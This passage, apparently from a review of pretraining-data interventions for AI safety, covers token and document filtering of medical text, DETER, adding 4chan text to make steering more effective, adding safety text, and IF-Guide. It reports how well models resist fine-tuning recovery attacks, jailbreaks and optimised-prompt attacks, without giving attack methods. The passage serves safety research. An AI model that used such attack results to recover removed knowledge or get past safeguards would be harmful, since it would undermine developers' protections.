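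They tested two versions. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens in the port's history, but the training program ignores its predictions of them. In removal, the program also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Labelling tokens is harder than labelling pages because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Other researchers had already split an existing language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each responding to a particular theme. Rathi and Radford picked out about 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them responded strongly. They also included neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, to capture whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a classifier with 224 million parameters to reproduce the labels and ran it on the full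 corpus.

Researchers varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50% in models with 521 million parameters. For any given rise in loss on medical text, filtering individual tokens harmed performance on biology less than filtering whole documents did.

They express the effect as a compute slowdown, which is a compute multiplier used in reverse:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

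For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. Both effects grew with model size. The larger figure is less certain because it seems to require extending the unfiltered models' loss curve to well below the smallest model's compute. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so the largest model used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest.

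Exam results support the main finding without relying on that extrapolation. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model that lacks medical knowledge can still learn to decline medical questions. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model declined ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. They suggest that the token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text. Consistent with this, filtered models could recognise medicine as a whole but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

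The method depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier in larger models, but it also removes more useful text and raises the loss on everything else.

### Training against the removed text

A developer can also use the removed text to train the model away from a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents most related to medicine from FineWeb-Edu, up to 20% of its tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, changing the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on them.

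They then fine-tuned each model on medical research articles and counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such articles. The table shows results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle column compares each model before fine-tuning with the unfiltered one, on the kinds of text that the document filter kept.

| Method | Change in loss on other text | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
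|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | +0.06 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | 0.23 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | 2.09 million |

The unlearning method scrambles the finished model's internal representation of medicine. DETER required 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering at this size, but only three times as much in models with 113 million parameters. Token filtering had an advantage over document filtering of about a factor of two here, while Rathi and Radford's results for models with 1.8 billion parameters imply a factor of nearly nine.

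Even the largest of these amounts, 2.09 million tokens, is only 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million tokens. The way each team measured recovery probably explains much of this difference. A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, is far too little to teach a model medicine, but it may be enough to teach the style and layout of research articles, which lowers the loss on them. *Deep Ignorance* tested specific facts, and style helps much less with those.

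Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model with only one random seed. Like Rathi and Radford, they tested medicine and not a dangerous subject.

### When toxic text makes toxicity easier to remove

Toxicity is more a way of writing than a body of facts, and filtering affects the two differently. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text from C4 or the Pile made a model write less toxic text but also made it worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering for quality instead made the model write more toxic text.

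In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that some toxic text in pretraining can be useful. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, in steps of 5% up to 25%. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on 20 to 26 billion tokens, using two random seeds for each mixture.

Training on more 4chan text generally made the models more toxic. The researchers then applied steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text. After steering, the model whose training data was 10% 4chan text was the least toxic. Toxicity was higher in steered models trained on larger shares of 4chan text, but still lower than in the steered model trained without any.

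The table gives toxicity scores on two sets of prompts and loss on ordinary web text. An automatic classifier rated toxicity from 0 to 100.

| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| No 4chan, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| No 4chan, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
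| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Steering harms general ability, so the fairest comparison is between models with similar losses. The 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, and it also had a lower loss. At losses of 2.85 and 2.88, the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on the other test. The very low scores in the last row come with a large rise in loss.

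The benefit also appeared with DPO, a training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, the model with 10% 4chan text scored 27.5 on ToxiGen and the clean model scored 38.9. The gap was much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, with scores of 37.6 and 39.3.

Li and colleagues explain the benefit by how a model stores concepts. It represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

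E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

where v(i) is the direction for concept i, a vector of length 1. Suppose toxicity has the direction (1, 0) and slang has the direction (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.8, so moving the activations by 1 away from toxicity also moves them by 0.8 away from slang. If slang had the direction (0, 1), the same move would leave it unchanged. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, giving a rare feature more training data lowered its entanglement.

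The evidence for this in the real language models is less direct. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations recognised toxic text better, by about one percentage point on average, when a model had trained with 25% 4chan text. Li and colleagues report that attacks with specially optimised prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% against the strongly steered clean model, but with 200 prompts, that gap could be due to chance. Li and colleagues advise against using 25% toxic text and say that developers should experiment to find the right amount for their own models.

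### Adding safety text

Developers can also keep the information in harmful pages but change how it is presented. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on safe text. For the others, they added safety text from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. This text included harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request.

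When Sam and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining with ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue harmful requests. Adding safety text after 20% or 60% of training gave the best results with this method, but adding it from the start worked best when they used a search that drops continuations the model itself flags as harmful. They had no model trained on the original harmful pages, so their results don't show that filtering is worse than doing nothing.

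*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) included an unfiltered model. The models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. For the filtered model, the researchers ignored the loss on every document that a classifier rated as harmful. These documents made up 5.5% of the tokens. Other models trained on all the text plus short first-person comments on about a tenth of the documents. A language model wrote the comments, judging each document by a written set of values. The comments added about 0.55% to the training text.

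All the models trained with comments resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) better than both the filtered and the unfiltered model. Adding comments from the start of pretraining also made a model about 18 percentage points less likely than the unfiltered model to pick the risky option in moral dilemmas. Neither filtering alone nor adding comments only near the end of pretraining gave this improvement, which depended on later training with answers in the same style as the comments.

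### Finding the text that causes toxicity

Toxicity filters usually look for banned words or use a classifier. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) instead uses influence functions to estimate how training data affects toxic completions rather than validation loss.

Simply deleting the highest-scoring text worked poorly, partly because high-scoring documents contained many harmless tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the". In a model with 160 million parameters, removing up to 10% of the training examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

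Coalson and colleagues therefore scored single tokens and subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic outputs. They marked 2% of tokens, including some neighbours of high-scoring ones, and changed the training loss to

loss = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + Σ log p(marked tokens)

The second sum decreases as the model gives the marked tokens a lower probability. Like DETER, the method both withholds unwanted text and trains the model against it.

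The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, the researchers generated 25 completions and checked whether any was toxic. In the two filtered versions, they replaced the removed text with clean text.

| Training | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity on non-toxic text | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 59.1% | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Banned words removed | 44.8% | 18.48 | 49.8% |
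| Text flagged by a toxicity classifier removed | 35.7% | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.22 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than either filter, but it raised perplexity by 19%. Coalson and colleagues attribute this increase to their small training set of 1 billion tokens and expect a smaller one with more data. Applying the same penalty while fine-tuning an already trained model reduced toxicity substantially with almost no loss of fluency.

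Scoring the billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model would have taken 145 hours on one H100 chip. Using a smaller model and lower numerical precision cut this to 7.5 hours. At that rate, a trillion tokens would still take 7,500 hours.

### Why filtering works better on knowledge than on behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked well for biology because precise scientific facts come from a small part of the corpus, so a model trained without that part doesn't learn them. Filtering worked poorly for toxicity, they argue, because insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no rare facts, and a model can learn the necessary words and attitudes from all sorts of text. To check this, they attacked models from an earlier project that had filtered harmful text in general. Those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

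*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* similarly concludes from several studies that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but filtering out toxic text or narrow scientific topics does not. It also cites a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. A narrow topic may be hard to remove because a model can work out much of it from related subjects left in the corpus.

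The evidence for broad domains is still limited. The experiments tested models on medicine or on harmless questions related to weapons, and the largest models had 6.9 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, although filtering worked better on larger models in their tests.

### Whether removing harmful content speeds up learning

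None of these studies shows that removing harmful content clearly speeds up general learning, and none of the researchers set out to test this. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens and saw no general change in either direction.

Glarou and Jaggi's document filter lowered the loss on the remaining kinds of text by 0.02 to 0.03 at every model size, probably because with a fifth of the corpus gone, a run of the same length includes 25% more of the remaining text. The filter did not consistently improve performance on general exam questions, and it worsened performance on biology questions. The text it removed was medical, not harmful, and removing any other large subject would probably have a similar effect.

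In all four of their models, Coalson and colleagues found that filtering with a toxicity classifier lowered perplexity on non-toxic text by 0.5% to 1% but also lowered accuracy on LAMBADA by 1 to 1.8 percentage points. The filter therefore did not improve general ability overall.

Li and colleagues' results are also mixed. The model trained with 10% 4chan text had a slightly higher loss on ordinary web text than the clean model (2.62 against 2.60), even though it had seen as much C4 text and trained for longer. By that measure, leaving out the 4chan text saved compute. But a moderate amount of 4chan text slightly raised MMLU scores. Li and colleagues also cite *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* as evidence that toxicity filtering lowers performance in most areas of question answering.

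In Sam and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only on safe text averaged 36.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 37.2% for the model that saw safety text from the start. Nearly all of that gap comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the safe-only model scored 6.0% and the other model scored 12.7%. The rewritten pages may have preserved facts that the safe-only model never saw.
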